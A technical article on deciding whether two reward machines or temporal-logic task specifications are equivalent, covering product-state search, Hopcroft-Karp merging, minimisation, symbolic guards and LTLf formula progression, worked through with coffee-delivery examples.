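# Decidable Equivalence Checking for Reward Machines and Temporal-Logic Task Specifications

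## Reward machines, temporal-logic formulas and the ways two of them can be equal

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function computes that number and so defines the agent's task. Programmers usually write it as ordinary code, but they can also use more restricted forms. A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks the agent's progress and outputs a reward at each step. A temporal-logic formula describes which sequences of events count as success. Equivalence checking means using an algorithm to decide whether two such specifications have the same meaning.

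The question comes up whenever someone rewrites a task. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) describes writing reward machines by hand as labour-intensive and prone to errors that lead to unintended behaviour, and researchers have automated much of the work. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) automatically translates several temporal logics, as well as regular expressions, into reward machines. The algorithm in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) infers a machine from training episodes and replaces it when the observed rewards contradict it. In *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), a large language model writes both the machine and its vocabulary from a plain-language task description.

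All of this produces new versions of tasks, and whoever is responsible for the agent needs to know whether a new version still rewards the same behaviour as the old one. Comparing the two by reading them is unreliable, because machines with different numbers of states can give identical rewards, and one extra symbol in a formula can change which behaviour is rewarded.

### Environments, labels and traces

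The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set S of states, a finite set Act of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. If a run pays the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its return is the discounted sum

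r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and an optimal policy maximises the expected return. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 1 on the first step and for 0.9³ = 0.729 on the fourth, so the agent does better by finishing early. Some definitions allow γ = 1, but over infinite runs γ has to stay below 1 to guarantee that the sum converges.

The reward r(s, a, s′) depends on a single transition, but many tasks need rewards that also depend on earlier transitions. Camacho and colleagues give the example of opening a freezer, taking something out and closing the door. Whether closing the door deserves a reward depends on what the agent did before, which the current state may not record. Rewards that depend on history in this way are called non-Markovian.

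Raw states can also be awkward for specifying tasks, since a state may be just an array of pixels. A labelling function instead maps each step (s, a, s′) to a label, the set of propositions from a fixed finite set P that hold at that step. The standard example is the office gridworld in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). An agent moves in the four compass directions through a floor of rooms. Certain squares are marked with coffee, mail, an office, decorations that break when the agent steps on them, or one of four numbered or lettered places to visit. That makes eight propositions and 2⁸ = 256 conceivable labels. The gridworld produces only nine of them, because a square carries at most one mark.

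A trace is the finite or infinite sequence of labels that one run produces. A trace is feasible in an environment if some run there can produce it. In the office gridworld, for instance, coffee and office never hold at the same step of a feasible trace.

Specifications refer to the environment only through labels, so their meaning also depends on the labelling function. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the coffee proposition as true when the agent is on the coffee square, whereas Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, use c to mean that the agent has collected coffee. The same formula over c can therefore describe different tasks. An equivalence check compares specifications over the same propositions and takes the labelling function as fixed, so comparing reward machines cannot reveal the errors that a vision-language model sometimes makes when it assigns labels from images in Parac and Ardon's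 system.

### Reward machines

Technically, a reward machine is a Mealy machine, the type of automaton that emits an output on every transition. In a simple reward machine the outputs are plain numbers. Such a machine consists of:

- a finite set U of states, among them an initial state u₀;
- a set of terminal states, possibly empty;
- a transition function δ, which takes a state and a label and returns the next state;
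- an output function ρ, which takes a state and a label and returns a reward.

A machine in state u that reads the label σ outputs ρ(u, σ) and moves to δ(u, σ). Since δ and ρ are functions, every trace determines exactly one run and one sequence of rewards. In the more general definition of Toro Icarte and colleagues, a machine may output a reward function over (s, a, s′) at each step, so the reward can depend on details of the environment state that the labels omit. Simple machines are enough for most of what follows, and comparing two of them requires no access to environment states.

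Their example is coffee delivery in the office gridworld. The machine stays in u₀ until the agent reaches the coffee or a decoration. A decoration ends the episode without reward. Coffee takes the machine to u₁, where a decoration again ends the episode without reward and the office ends it with a reward of 1. Listing all 256 labels for each state would be tedious, so diagrams put a propositional formula and a reward on each arrow. With o for office and d for decoration, the arrow ⟨o ∧ ¬d, 1⟩ stands for every label that contains o but not d.

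The machine's states record history that the environment state does not. Arriving at the office gives a reward of 1 if the machine is in u₁ and 0 if it is in u₀, although the agent is on the same square in both cases. The reward is Markovian over pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state, so an ordinary learning algorithm can find a policy over those pairs. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any such policy has the same expected return in this enlarged MDP as in the original task. In their construction, the machine stays in its terminal state after the task ends and gives a reward of 0 from then on, so its output is also defined on infinite traces.

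### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a language for specifying concurrent programs. Its formulas are built from propositions, the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies), and temporal operators. A formula is true or false at each step i of a trace, counting from 0, and the trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at step 0. A proposition is true at step i if it belongs to the label of that step. The temporal operators work as follows, where c stands for coffee, o for office and d for decoration.

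- Next: X φ holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1. Example: c ∧ X o, coffee now and the office at the very next step.
- Until: φ U ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at some step k ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i up to, but not including, k. Example: ¬o U c, no office before coffee, and coffee does come.
- Eventually: F φ, short for true U φ, holds at step i if φ holds at i or at some later step. Example: F c, coffee sooner or later.
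- Always: G φ, short for ¬F¬φ, holds at step i if φ holds at i and at every later step. Example: G ¬d, no decoration ever.

F covers the present step as well as the future, which writers easily overlook. The operators nest freely. For example, *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) specifies a delivery robot with G(req → F deliver) ∧ G(low → X charge), which means that every request eventually leads to a delivery and that whenever the battery is low, the robot charges at the next step.

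LTL is interpreted over infinite traces. Many learning tasks come in episodes that end, and for these tasks researchers use LTLf, which has the same syntax but is interpreted over finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi study it in detail in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Its semantic clauses have one extra condition, that every step they mention must lie inside the trace. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) points out that removing this condition gives back the semantics of LTL.

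The extra condition matters most at the last step, where X φ is false for every φ because no next step exists. Fionda and colleagues' robot therefore violates its specification if the battery runs low at the final step, even though it had no chance to charge. To allow this case, an author can use a second operator, weak next, which is always true at the last step. *LeanLTL* (2025), a treatment of these logics for the proof assistant Lean, gives weak next an equivalent form using ordinary next, X φ ∨ ¬X true, which means that φ holds at the next step or there is no next step.

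Larger differences appear when always (G) and eventually (F) are adjacent. Over infinite traces, G F c requires coffee infinitely often, which suits a patrol, while F G c means "from some point on, always coffee". De Giacomo and Vardi show that over finite traces both formulas require only that c hold at the last step. Moving a formula from one kind of trace to the other can therefore change the task even if every symbol stays the same.

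For some formulas the choice is harmless. A formula is co-safe if every infinite trace that satisfies it has a finite prefix, called a good prefix, that guarantees satisfaction however the trace continues. F c is co-safe because once coffee has occurred, no later event can make the formula false. An infinite trace satisfies F c under LTL exactly when one of its finite prefixes satisfies F c under LTLf. The three coffee formulas below also have this property.

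### Why no algorithm can compare arbitrary reward code

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of general programs that take the history of a run and return a reward, whether the two always return the same number. This follows from the halting problem, since no algorithm can determine for every program whether it eventually stops. We can build two reward functions from any program Q. After a history of n steps, the first runs Q for n steps and returns 1 if Q has stopped by then, and 0 otherwise. The second always returns 0. The two functions agree on every history exactly when Q never stops, so an algorithm that could always decide their equivalence would solve the halting problem. The problem is therefore undecidable even for reward functions that return an answer on every history. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, as opposed to how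 their text looks, including whether a program returns the same rewards as a given reference function.

When histories can be arbitrarily long, testing can show that two reward programs differ but not that they are equal. If both programs always return a value, a search through longer and longer histories will eventually find a disagreement if there is one. But a search that has found none after a million steps may still find one later. For a Markovian reward over a finite set of states, a checker could settle the question by evaluating both programs on every triple (s, a, s′), again provided that they return.

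A finite set of machine states removes the obstacle for history-dependent rewards too. Simulating Q for more steps can take more memory, but a reward machine has a fixed number of states, and its future rewards depend only on its current state and the labels still to come. Two machines with m and n states that read the same trace side by side can occupy at most m × n different pairs of states, so a search through those pairs must finish. The same reasoning applies to temporal logic because, as Camacho and colleagues explain, every LTLf formula has a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. LTL over infinite traces has a similar translation, into automata that read infinite sequences. The argument depends on the number of states being finite. Alechina and Logan note that a reward automaton with just two unbounded counters can encode any problem a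 Turing machine can represent, and the halting problem is then an obstacle again.

### Three versions of a coffee task

Consider the instruction "get coffee and go to the office". Over the propositions c and o it has at least three plausible renderings:

- A = F(c ∧ F o)
- B = F(c ∧ X F o)
- C = F c ∧ F o

Formula A holds if coffee occurs at some step and the office occurs at that step or later. Formula B adds a next operator, so the office must come strictly after the coffee. Formula C requires both events, in any order.

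These examples are realistic. Camacho and colleagues formalise "collecting wood and iron in any order, and using the factory afterwards" with subformulas such as F(got_wood ∧ F used_factory), which have the same form as A. Read literally, their formula accepts a trace in which the agent gets the wood and uses the factory in a single step, although the task description requires the factory to be used afterwards. Alechina and Logan chain coffee, mail and office in the same way, with no next operator between the errands.

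Turning a formula into a reward also requires a rule for when to give reward and how much. The machines for A, B and C give a reward of 1 at the step that first completes the task and then stop. They give 0 at every other step. All three have the initial state u₀ and the terminal state t. In every state, any label not mentioned below keeps the machine in that state and gives a reward of 0.

The machine for A has one more state, u₁, for "coffee done, office still to do". From u₀, the label {c} leads to u₁ with reward 0, while {c, o} completes the task and leads to t with reward 1. From u₁, any label containing o ({o} or {c, o}) leads to t with reward 1.

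The machine for B has the same three states and differs in one transition. From u₀, the label {c, o} leads to u₁ and gives reward 0, just as {c} does, because an office visit in the same step as the coffee does not count. The machine then stays in u₁ until it reads a label that contains o.

C needs four states, since its states must record which errand the agent ran first. From u₀, the label {c} leads to a state "coffee done" and {o} leads to a state "office done", both with reward 0, while {c, o} leads straight to t with reward 1. The machine stays in "coffee done" until a label contains o, and in "office done" until a label contains c. In both cases, that label leads to t with reward 1.

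A few ordinary test deliveries would not reveal a difference between the three versions or a fault in any of them. On the trace {}, {c}, {}, {o}, for example, the machine for A passes through u₀, u₀, u₁, u₁ and t and outputs rewards 0, 0, 0, 1. The machines for B and C output the same rewards, so all three give a return of 0.729 at γ = 0.9.

Two people can agree on formula A and still build machines with different rewards, because the formula does not specify when the reward is given. Camacho and colleagues give the agent the reward at every step at which the history so far satisfies the formula. Once a trace has satisfied A, it continues to do so, so under their rule the agent would receive 1 at every step from then on. At γ = 0.9, those rewards add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, counted from the moment of completion, whereas the machine above gives 1 in total. Camacho and colleagues prevent this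 repetition within the formula. Their coffee task, which also forbids decorations, includes the clause G(c → G(o ↔ final)), where final marks the last step of the trace. After coffee, the office may occur only at the end of the history, so the history satisfies the formula at the moment of delivery and at no later step.

### Five kinds of equivalence

A distinguishing trace is a trace on which two specifications give different verdicts or different rewards. Whether two specifications describe "the same task" depends on which traces matter and what has to match, and the literature uses several definitions.

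- Language equivalence holds between two formulas or automata that accept exactly the same traces.
- Output equivalence holds between two reward machines that emit the same sequence of rewards on every trace.
- Environment-relative equivalence holds between two specifications that agree on every feasible trace of a given environment, though perhaps not on others; Xu and colleagues point out that several reward machines can encode one environment's rewards in this sense.
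- Return equivalence holds between two reward machines that give the same discounted sum of rewards on every infinite trace.
- Policy equivalence holds between two reward machines that have the same optimal policies in a given environment; Shehab and colleagues use a version of it because an observer who sees only optimal behaviour cannot tell such machines apart.

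## Comparing two reward machines state by state

Output equivalence is the strictest of these relations. Two machines that emit the same rewards on every trace also agree on every feasible trace, give the same returns and have the same optimal policies in every environment. It is also the simplest to check. An algorithm runs both machines in step on the same labels and records which pairs of states they can be in at the same time.

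### The pair search

Suppose the machines have initial states u₀ and v₀, transition functions δ₁ and δ₂, and output functions ρ₁ and ρ₂. Their product is the automaton whose states are pairs (u, v) and which moves on the label σ from (u, v) to (δ₁(u, σ), δ₂(v, σ)). The algorithm explores the product breadth-first:

1. Put the pair (u₀, v₀) in a queue and mark it as seen.
2. If the queue is empty, stop and report that the machines are equivalent. Otherwise remove the pair (u, v) at the front.
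3. For each label σ, compare ρ₁(u, σ) with ρ₂(v, σ). If they differ, stop and report a difference.
4. If they are equal, work out the pair of next states. If this pair is new, mark it as seen, note that it came from (u, v) by σ, and add it to the back of the queue.
5. After the last label, go back to step 2.

When the search stops at a difference, the notes from step 4 lead back to the initial pair. Reading them forwards from that pair and appending the last σ gives a distinguishing trace. Norton (2009), in *Algorithms for testing equivalence of finite automata*, built this feature into a teaching program to give students a string that shows their automaton is wrong.

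The first half of the correctness proof covers the case where the search reports a difference at (u, v) on σ. Some trace takes the first machine to u and the second to v. Extending that trace with σ makes the machines output different rewards, so they are not equivalent.

Suppose the queue runs empty, and let R be the set of pairs seen. R contains (u₀, v₀), the two states in each pair of R give equal rewards on every label, and every label leads from a pair in R to a pair in R. A relation with the last two properties is a bisimulation. On any trace, the pair of current states starts in R and stays there, so the machines give equal rewards at every step. This also holds for infinite traces, because two infinite reward sequences that differ must differ at some finite step.

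The reported trace is also as short as possible. The search processes pairs in order of how many labels it takes to reach them, so a shorter distinguishing trace would have stopped it earlier.

If the two machines have m and n states and there are k labels, the search makes at most m × n × k comparisons, so it always stops. Almeida, Moreira and Reis (2009), in *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages*, prove termination and correctness for automata that only accept or reject. Pous (2014), in *Symbolic Algorithms for Language Equivalence and Kleene Algebra with Tests*, allows each state to have an output from any fixed set. A reward machine fits Pous's version if we treat each state's row of rewards, one for each label, as its output.

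Pous also points out that replacing the equality test with a "less than or equal" test gives a one-sided check. For reward machines, this version decides whether a new machine gives more reward than the old one at any step.

### The search on the coffee machines

The machines for A (coffee, then the office at the same step or later) and B (coffee, then the office at a strictly later step) read the labels {}, {c}, {o} and {c, o}. From the pair (u₀, u₀), both give a reward of 0 on the first three labels. On {c, o}, the machine for A gives 1 and the machine for B gives 0, so the search stops with a one-step trace that distinguishes them. This trace is not feasible in the office gridworld, so a check restricted to feasible traces must exclude it.

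Comparing A with C (both errands in any order) takes longer. Each cell below gives the reward from A's machine, the reward from C's machine and the next pair.

| Pair (A, C) | {} | {c} | {o} | {c, o} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u₀, u₀) | 0, 0; same pair | 0, 0; (u₁, coffee done) | 0, 0; (u₀, office done) | 1, 1; (t, t) |
| (u₁, coffee done) | 0, 0; same pair | 0, 0; same pair | 1, 1; (t, t) | 1, 1; (t, t) |
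| (u₀, office done) | 0, 0; same pair | 0, 1; difference | | |

The office visit that took the machines to (u₀, office done) counts for C but not for A, so coffee at the next step completes only C. The distinguishing trace is {o}, {c}. The search made 10 comparisons out of a possible 3 × 4 × 4 = 48.

### Merging states instead of listing pairs

The pair search does some unnecessary work. If u must match v, v must match u′, and u′ must match v′, then u must match v′, but the search examines (u, v′) separately. John Hopcroft and Richard Karp avoided this extra check in *A Linear Algorithm for Testing Equivalence of Finite Automata* (1971).

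Their method sorts the states of both machines into classes, starting with a separate class for each state. It merges the classes of u₀ and v₀ and queues that pair. For each queued pair and each label, it looks up the classes of the two next states. If the classes differ, it merges them and queues the pair of next states. There are m + n classes at the start and each merge removes one, so the method processes at most m + n − 1 pairs.

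The method can skip pairs because, if it finishes without finding a difference in rewards, "being in the same class" is a bisimulation. A chain of merged pairs connects any two states in the same class. The states in each merged pair have equal rewards, and their next states share a class, so the same is true of the two states at the ends of the chain. The merged pairs alone may not form a bisimulation. *Sound up-to techniques and Complete abstract domains* (2018) treats them as an example of a simulation "up to" equivalence, a general way of keeping such proofs small.

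Hopcroft and Karp's method can take far fewer steps than the pair search. Suppose two machines both give a reward of 1 whenever the label contains o, but one has a ring of 9 interchangeable states and the other a ring of 10. Each label moves both machines one state around their rings. Because 9 and 10 have no common factor, the pair search visits all 90 pairs, whereas Hopcroft and Karp's method needs 18 merges. *Trace semantics via determinization for probabilistic transition systems* (2018) gives a smaller example where the plain search records four pairs and the merging method stops after two, because the other two are the same pairs in reverse order.

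The method looks up and merges classes quickly using a union-find structure, in which each state points towards a representative of its class. In their abstract, Hopcroft and Karp bound the running time by a constant times the number of labels times the number of states in the larger automaton. Almeida and colleagues add a factor for the union-find operations. This factor grows without limit but is at most 4 for any input of practical size, so it is more careful to call the running time "almost linear".

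Almeida and colleagues also compare outputs during the search, whereas the original method compares them only at the end. They expect early stopping to help because two random automata are seldom equivalent. People who rewrite a reward machine usually intend the new one to match the old one, so full runs will be more common than with random automata.

The pseudocode of Almeida and colleagues queues the representatives of the two classes instead of the next states themselves. The verdict is still correct, but in the ring example this soon pairs two states of the ten-state machine with each other, and no trace leads to such a pair. A checker that queues the actual next states in first-in, first-out order can recover a distinguishing trace. This trace is again a shortest one, because a skipped pair can differ only if some pair merged earlier differs at least as soon.

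### Minimising the machines

Another method is to reduce both machines to their minimal forms and compare the results. *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (2025) lists this method alongside Hopcroft and Karp's. *A Report on Achieving Complete Regular-Expression Matching using Mealy Machines* (2022) shows that a Mealy machine has only one minimal complete form, apart from the names of its states. Two reward machines are therefore equivalent exactly when their minimal forms match.

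Minimisation works in the opposite direction from merging. It begins with large groups and splits them:

1. Group together all states with the same row of rewards.
2. If some label takes two states of one group to different groups, split that group accordingly.
3. Repeat until no group splits.

Applying this to the states of both machines at once makes a separate comparison of minimal forms unnecessary, since the machines are equivalent exactly when their initial states end up in the same group. For A and C, the first step groups the two initial states together, because both give a reward only on {c, o}. It also groups A's u₁ with C's "coffee done" and the terminal states with each other, and leaves "office done" in a group by itself. The label {o} then keeps A's machine in u₀ but takes C's machine to "office done". These states are in different groups, so the initial states separate and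 the machines are not equivalent.

The best known minimisation algorithm takes time proportional to k · N log N for N states. This is somewhat slower than merging, but it gives more information. In the example, it shows that A and C set the same remaining task once the agent has coffee. Xu and colleagues use these matches when their learner replaces one inferred reward machine with another. They prove that equivalent states have the same optimal Q-function, which gives the best expected return after each action in each environment state. The learner can therefore copy its estimates from a state in the old machine to an equivalent state in the new one instead of starting again.

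Programmers who want to reuse software for Moore machines, which attach outputs to states instead of transitions, first have to convert the reward machine, which can enlarge it. *A Report on Achieving Complete Regular-Expression Matching using Mealy Machines* gives a machine with 9 states that gains 3 states and 12 transitions when converted. Using the whole row of rewards as a state's output avoids this growth.

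### A bound on the shortest distinguishing trace

Xu and colleagues encode a reward machine as a DFA, so software for ordinary DFAs can also compare reward machines. The DFA reads pairs (σ, r) of a label and a reward. Its states are those of the reward machine plus a sink state ⊥. In state u, it moves to δ(u, σ) if r = ρ(u, σ), and to ⊥ otherwise. Every state except ⊥ is accepting, so the DFA accepts a sequence of pairs exactly when the reward machine outputs those rewards on those labels.

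For instance, the one-step sequence ({c, o}, 1) takes the DFA for A to t and the DFA for B to ⊥. Two reward machines are output-equivalent exactly when their DFAs accept the same language. Xu and colleagues allow any real number as r, but the alphabet can be kept finite by including only the rewards that appear in either machine, since both DFAs go to ⊥ on all others.

The encoding also limits the length of the shortest distinguishing trace. Xu and colleagues cite a textbook theorem that two inequivalent DFAs with p and q states disagree on some word of length at most p + q − 1. Two reward machines with m and n states become DFAs with m + 1 and n + 1 states, so if the machines differ, they differ on some trace of at most m + n + 1 steps. Xu and colleagues need a bound of this kind because their learner can correct a wrong machine only if its episodes are long enough to expose the error.

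Counting groups in the minimisation procedure gives a slightly better bound. If the machines differ, the first step produces at least two groups, based on traces of length 1. Each later round looks one step further ahead and adds at least one group, and there can be at most m + n groups. A trace of m + n − 1 steps is therefore always enough to distinguish the machines.

No smaller general bound is possible. For example, a one-state machine might never give a reward, while a ten-state machine gives a reward of 1 for every tenth coffee. The shortest trace that distinguishes them has 10 + 1 − 1 = 10 steps, so test episodes with nine or fewer coffees will never reveal the difference.

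Because of the bound, testing can in principle prove that two machines are equivalent, since it is enough for them to agree on all traces of length m + n − 1, but in practice there are too many traces to test. A and C would need 4⁶ = 4,096 test runs, while the pair search needs at most 48 comparisons.

### Large sets of labels

The factor k often contributes the most to the check's running time. With n propositions there are 2ⁿ labels, so the office gridworld has 256, and a task with 20 propositions has more than a million. Reward machines normally have far fewer arrows than labels, because the formula on each arrow, called its guard, covers many labels.

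A checker can work with the guards directly. At the pair (u, v), for each arrow leaving u (guard φ, reward r) and each arrow leaving v (guard ψ, reward s), it uses a SAT solver to test whether φ ∧ ψ is satisfiable. A SAT solver is a program that searches for truth values that make a formula true. If φ ∧ ψ is unsatisfiable, no label triggers both arrows, and the checker moves on. If it is satisfiable and r ≠ s, the solver returns a label on which the machines differ. If it is satisfiable and r = s, the checker adds the pair of target states to the queue, unless it has seen that pair before.

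In the initial state pair, the arrows leaving A's u₀ have guards c ∧ o, c ∧ ¬o and ¬c, and the arrows leaving B's u₀ have guards c and ¬c. Six satisfiability checks, one for each pair of guards, replace 256 label comparisons. The conjunction (c ∧ o) ∧ c is satisfiable, and the two arrows with those guards give rewards 1 and 0, so the checker finds the same difference as before.

*On the Complexity of Symbolic Finite-State Automata* (Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles, 2020) bounds the number of satisfiability checks needed for a closely related problem, deciding whether one automaton accepts everything another does. The bound is the product of the two state counts and the two maximum numbers of arrows leaving a state. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a single check can be slow in the worst case. A check is easy when every guard is a conjunction such as o ∧ ¬d, because the checker only has to look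 for a proposition that appears both with and without a negation. But rewriting an arbitrary guard of length l as separate arrows of this kind can multiply the number of arrows by up to 2ˡ.

Pous uses binary decision diagrams instead. A diagram tests the propositions in a fixed order, skips those that don't affect the result, and stores identical subdiagrams once. For a reward machine, each leaf would hold a reward and a next state. To compare two states, the algorithm follows their diagrams in parallel and collects the pairs of leaves it reaches.

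In Pous's example, with five states and three propositions, the label-by-label search queues eight pairs each time it processes a new one and discards 20 redundant pairs at the end. The version with decision diagrams queues three pairs in total. Adding an irrelevant fourth proposition would double the work of the label-by-label search without affecting the version with diagrams. With diagrams, a distinguishing trace also needs to specify only the propositions that the algorithm tested along the way. However, the diagrams grow exponentially for some formulas.

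### Missing transitions, terminal states and rounding

The proof assumes that δ and ρ each have exactly one value for every state and label. Hand-written guards can break this assumption in two ways. If two guards at a state are true for the same label but their arrows differ in next state or reward, the machine's behaviour depends on which arrow the program tries first. If no guard at a state is true for some label, that label has no arrow. A SAT solver can detect both faults before the comparison starts by checking, for each state, whether two guards with differing arrows can be true together and whether all the guards can be false together.

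Conventions for missing transitions vary. In the diagrams of Xu and colleagues, as in the machines for A, B and C, a missing arrow means that the machine stays in its current state and gives reward 0. The faster of their two inference algorithms instead sends missing transitions to a sink state with a fixed but arbitrary reward. Comparing the inferred machine with the true one may then show a difference caused only by this arbitrary choice.

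Gaps can also cause errors in the reward. Suppose a program moves the machine to the terminal state whenever a label matches no arrow, and looks up the reward from the old and new states, ignoring the label. If the coffee task's machine is missing the arrow for decorations in u₁, stepping on a decoration takes it from u₁ to the terminal state, and the agent receives the reward of 1 intended for a delivery. A checker therefore has to complete both machines by the rule that the training code uses.

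*Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* (Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues, 2022) takes a gap to mean that any output is acceptable from then on. Two machines are compatible if, for every input sequence, both allow at least one common output. Compatibility is not transitive. A machine that does not specify a reward for coffee is compatible with one that gives 1 and with one that gives 0, but those two are not compatible with each other. The pair search can still decide compatibility if it ignores labels on which either machine has a gap. Hopcroft and Karp's shortcut fails because it relies on transitivity. Minimisation also becomes NP-complete.

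The checker also needs a convention for terminal states. Toro Icarte and colleagues set rewards to 0 after the task ends, so the search treats a terminal state as equal to an ordinary state that loops forever with reward 0. The two differ in training, because the terminal state ends the episode and the looping state lets it continue until a time limit. The checker can detect this difference by comparing both the reward and an end-of-episode flag at each step.

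Storing rewards as floating-point numbers introduces rounding. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a machine that computes a reward this way differs from one whose author typed 0.3. Exact fractions avoid the problem. Alternatively, a check can accept reward differences up to some tolerance ε, in which case the returns of two matching machines can differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 10ε at γ = 0.9. However, closeness within a tolerance is not transitive, since 0 is within ε of 0.8ε and 0.8ε is within ε of 1.6ε, but 0 and 1.6ε differ by more than ε. A check with a tolerance should therefore use the pair search and not merge states.

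### Rewards that depend on the environment state

A reward machine that is not simple outputs functions of (s, a, s′) instead of numbers. The pair search still finds the pairs of machine states that can occur together, because transitions depend only on labels. But at each pair (u, v), the checker must now decide whether two functions are equal, and the difficulty of the whole check depends on how those functions are written.

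In a finite environment, the checker can evaluate both functions on every step. The office gridworld has 9 × 12 = 108 squares and 4 actions, which makes 108 × 4 × 108 = 46,656 conceivable steps for each pair of machine states, few enough for a computer to check easily. This is impossible in environments with continuous states, but the checker can still compare functions from some restricted classes. For example, two polynomials in real variables are equal everywhere exactly when their coefficients match.

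No general algorithm can decide whether two reward machines are equivalent if they can use arbitrary code over an infinite state space, because it would also solve the halting problem. This holds even for machines with a single state, which Toro Icarte and colleagues note can express any reward function that depends only on the current step.

The checker can still do a partial check by treating each reward function as a symbol and counting two functions as equal only if their code is identical. If it reports that the machines are equivalent, the result is reliable, provided that the code always returns the same value for the same step. A reported difference may be wrong, because different code can compute the same function.

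## Comparing two temporal-logic formulas through automata

The pair search works on states, which formulas don't have, so a checker can first translate each LTLf formula into an equivalent DFA. It can then search the product of the two DFAs, much as it would for two reward machines, to decide whether the formulas are language-equivalent. If they are, they have the same truth value at every step of every run, so any rule that computes rewards from a formula's truth values so far gives the same rewards for both.

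### The symmetric-difference product

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use this check to compare candidate formulas. For two LTLf formulas φ and ψ, it has three steps:

1. Translate φ and ψ into DFAs.
2. Form the product of the two DFAs, and make a pair of states accepting if exactly one of its two states is accepting.
3. Search for an accepting pair that some trace can reach from the initial pair.

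The product accepts exactly the traces that satisfy one formula and violate the other, a set called the symmetric difference. If the search finds no accepting pair, the set is empty and the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, the path to the accepting pair gives a distinguishing trace.

The machines for the coffee formulas A, B and C become suitable DFAs if we drop the rewards, make t the only accepting state and let it loop on every label. The product for A and B then has four reachable pairs: (u₀, u₀), (u₁, u₁), (t, u₁) and (t, t). Only (t, u₁) is accepting, and the label {c, o} leads to it directly from the initial pair, so the checker returns the same one-step trace as before.

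To test whether B implies A, the acceptance rule changes so that a pair is accepting only when B's state is accepting and A's is not. No reachable pair meets this condition, so every trace that satisfies B also satisfies A. Replacing A with B therefore makes the task stricter without counting any new behaviour as success.

Most of the work lies in step 1. An older route goes through first-order logic, with variables that stand for steps of the trace. De Giacomo and Vardi give the translation. Formula A becomes

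∃x (c(x) ∧ ∃y (x ≤ y ∧ o(y))),

which means that coffee occurs at some step x and the office at some step y no earlier than x. The program MONA turns such formulas into minimised DFAs, and a package called LTLf2DFA connects LTLf to MONA. *First-Order vs. Second-Order Encodings for LTLf-to-Automata Translation* (2019) compares several ways of writing the input that MONA receives. A newer route skips this detour and computes the automaton's states directly from the formula by a method called progression.

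### Formula progression

After the agent has taken a step, part of a formula may already be settled. Progression rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Roy and Huang first push all negations down to the propositions and then apply these rules for a label σ:

- A proposition p becomes true if σ contains p, and false otherwise. For ¬p the results are the other way round.
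- The two sides of φ ∧ ψ and φ ∨ ψ progress separately.
- X φ becomes φ ∧ F true. The added F true holds on every trace except the empty one, so it ensures that a next step exists.
- F φ becomes (φ progressed by σ) ∨ F φ. Either φ starts to come true now, or the obligation remains.
- G φ becomes (φ progressed by σ) ∧ G φ.
- φ U ψ becomes (ψ progressed by σ) ∨ ((φ progressed by σ) ∧ φ U ψ).

Each formula also has an end value, which is 1 if the formula holds when the trace stops at that point and 0 otherwise. The end value is 1 for true, for negated propositions and for formulas that begin with G. It is 0 for false, for propositions and for formulas that begin with X, F or U. The end value of a conjunction is the smaller of the end values of its two parts, and the end value of a disjunction is the larger.

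To compare φ and ψ, the algorithm runs a breadth-first search over pairs of formulas, starting from (φ, ψ). It progresses both formulas by each label and stops when it dequeues a pair whose end values differ. It does not expand a pair of identical formulas, because no continuation can distinguish them. All the pairs in the search are states of the symmetric-difference product, but the algorithm creates each one only when it reaches it.

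For A = F(c ∧ F o) and B = F(c ∧ X F o), one step of progression gives:

| Label | A becomes | B becomes |
|---|---|---|
| {} or {o} | A | B |
| {c} | F o ∨ A | (F o ∧ F true) ∨ B |
| {c, o} | true | (F o ∧ F true) ∨ B |

The end values of A and B are both 0 initially and after {c}. After {c, o}, A's end value is 1 and B's is 0, so the search returns the same one-step trace as the product of the two DFAs.

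When two formulas are equivalent, the search ends only when it finds no new pairs. Suppose someone rewrites A as A′ = F(c ∧ o) ∨ B, so that the errands happen either in the same step or strictly one after the other. The search starts from (A, A′), and the labels {} and {o} lead back to that pair. The label {c, o} turns both formulas into true. Only {c} leads to a new pair, F o ∨ A and (F o ∧ F true) ∨ A′. From there, {} and {c} lead to a third pair, F o ∨ A and F o ∨ A′, and any label with o turns both formulas into true. The third pair leads only to itself or to true on both sides. The search has found no difference in end values, so it reports that A and A′ are equivalent. The two formulas in the third pair are not textually identical, but the three pairs, together with (true, true), form a bisimulation like those for reward machines.

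Progression could in principle keep producing longer formulas forever. Roy and Huang prevent this by storing each formula as a disjunction of clauses, where each clause is a conjunction of subformulas of the original, and by deleting any clause that contains another. Only finitely many such sets of clauses exist. For A, which has six possible building blocks, the general bound is 2⁶⁴ formulas, or about 18 quintillion, but progression reaches only three: A, F o ∨ A and true.

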